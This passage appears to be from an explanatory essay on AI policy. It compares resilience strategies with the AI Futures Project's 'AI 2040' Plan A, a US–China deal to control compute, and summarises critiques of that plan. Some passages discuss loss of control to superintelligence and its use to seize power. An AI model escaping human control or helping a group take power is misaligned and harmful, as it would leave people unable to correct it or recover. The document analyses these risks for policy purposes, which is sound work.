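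*AI is not normal technology* objects to the inference that because AI's effects will arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies. It nevertheless suggests that the normal-technology view's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, since if AI isn't normal, it is even more important not to slow down the defenders. The case for resilience therefore doesn't depend entirely on the normal-technology view. Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper that explicitly covers AGI and superintelligence.

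More seriously, people can recover only from harm that leaves them able to act. Patching software helps against a hacker with an AI tool, but it may do little against an uncontrolled superintelligence or a small group that has used one to seize power. In the regret table, resilience should produce low regret for most dates, but someone who fears loss of control in 2028 will expect a very large loss in the 2028 column.

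Resilience also needs many organisations to act, and that takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't good at the work this requires, such as passing laws, finding money and coordinating agencies. They said it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and audits. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

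### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks the world needs much more time than resilience alone would give it. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around what it calls Plan A. *AI 2040* recommends the plan rather than forecasting that governments will adopt it, but it does try to predict what would follow if they did. The group wrote it as a story because it believes most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in plausible detail how they would succeed.

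In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and that the deal delays it until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 blog post by someone who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
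2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use, and find about 98.5 per cent of them.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's inspectors can visit.
4. From the early 2030s they let companies build more capable AI, under a limit that both countries raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human minds. They keep these systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment.
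6. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give them some control over government, and superintelligence follows.

The pace is a compromise because a slower schedule would give researchers more time, but treaties tend to break down, and better chips would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. A secret project might also be using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, though the AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox say that even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

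To discourage cheating, each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that it might not hold, and that its failure could be worse than having no deal. Plan A restrains software progress while computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks. In 2040, it would be about 625 times as fast and could take about 14 hours.

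How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk would otherwise be 10 per cent, a broken deal could make it much higher.

Forethought is most worried about whether a country would carry out its threat. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres, but it expects to lose its own in return, and the Americans may already have copied their new software elsewhere. Both countries also keep some chips in storage. After an exchange of attacks, China would have about a tenth of America's computing power instead of half. It might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval.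 But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry, which is far more harm than a false alarm would do with most triggers.

Forethought leans towards restricting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Its argument is close to adaptive pathways. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could add chips later, but if they had already built enormous data centres, they would be very reluctant to destroy them. However, new software is easier to steal than hardware, and the systems it produces may be harder to understand. Forethought sympathises with the overall plan but isn't sure which route is safer.

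*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, that the plan doesn't say how the two governments would settle disputes before resorting to destruction. In one episode of the scenario, China's regulators want to allow a new training technique and America's want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. Unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect, a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. The critic also doubts that China would see a need for such an intrusive deal, given its industrial strength and the gap of only about eight months between its models and America's.

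The same critic fears surveillance, because governments checking how companies use their chips would have access to most of what people ask AI to do. The plan reserves some computing power for private use, but fully protected uses get at most one-millionth as much as uses with no privacy protection. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that even without a procedure for disputes it would improve on the present. The author also argued that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI.

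Time may be the plan's biggest difficulty. *Introducing Plan A* says the inspection technology would take one or two years to prepare. Even if work had begun in earnest when the plan came out, the technology would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying how AI chips are used. Four months after publishing a scenario with a deal in 2029, the AI Futures Project put the chance of superintelligence before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The project had chosen 2029 only because a story needs dates, and it wanted a deal soon. But by its own forecast, even a prompt start might have been too late. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the project gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

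Work on inspection technology could still be worthwhile at those odds, because any agreement to limit AI would need it. A government can pay for that work without deciding whether to seek a deal. It can't put off a decision about open models for long, since developers keep releasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor want open models available to defenders and researchers, while Plan A would ban new advanced ones, although the author who replied to the critic said the plan could work without the ban. A government that allows open models can still ban future ones, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If it bans them now, it can lift the ban later, but defenders have to work without them until then.
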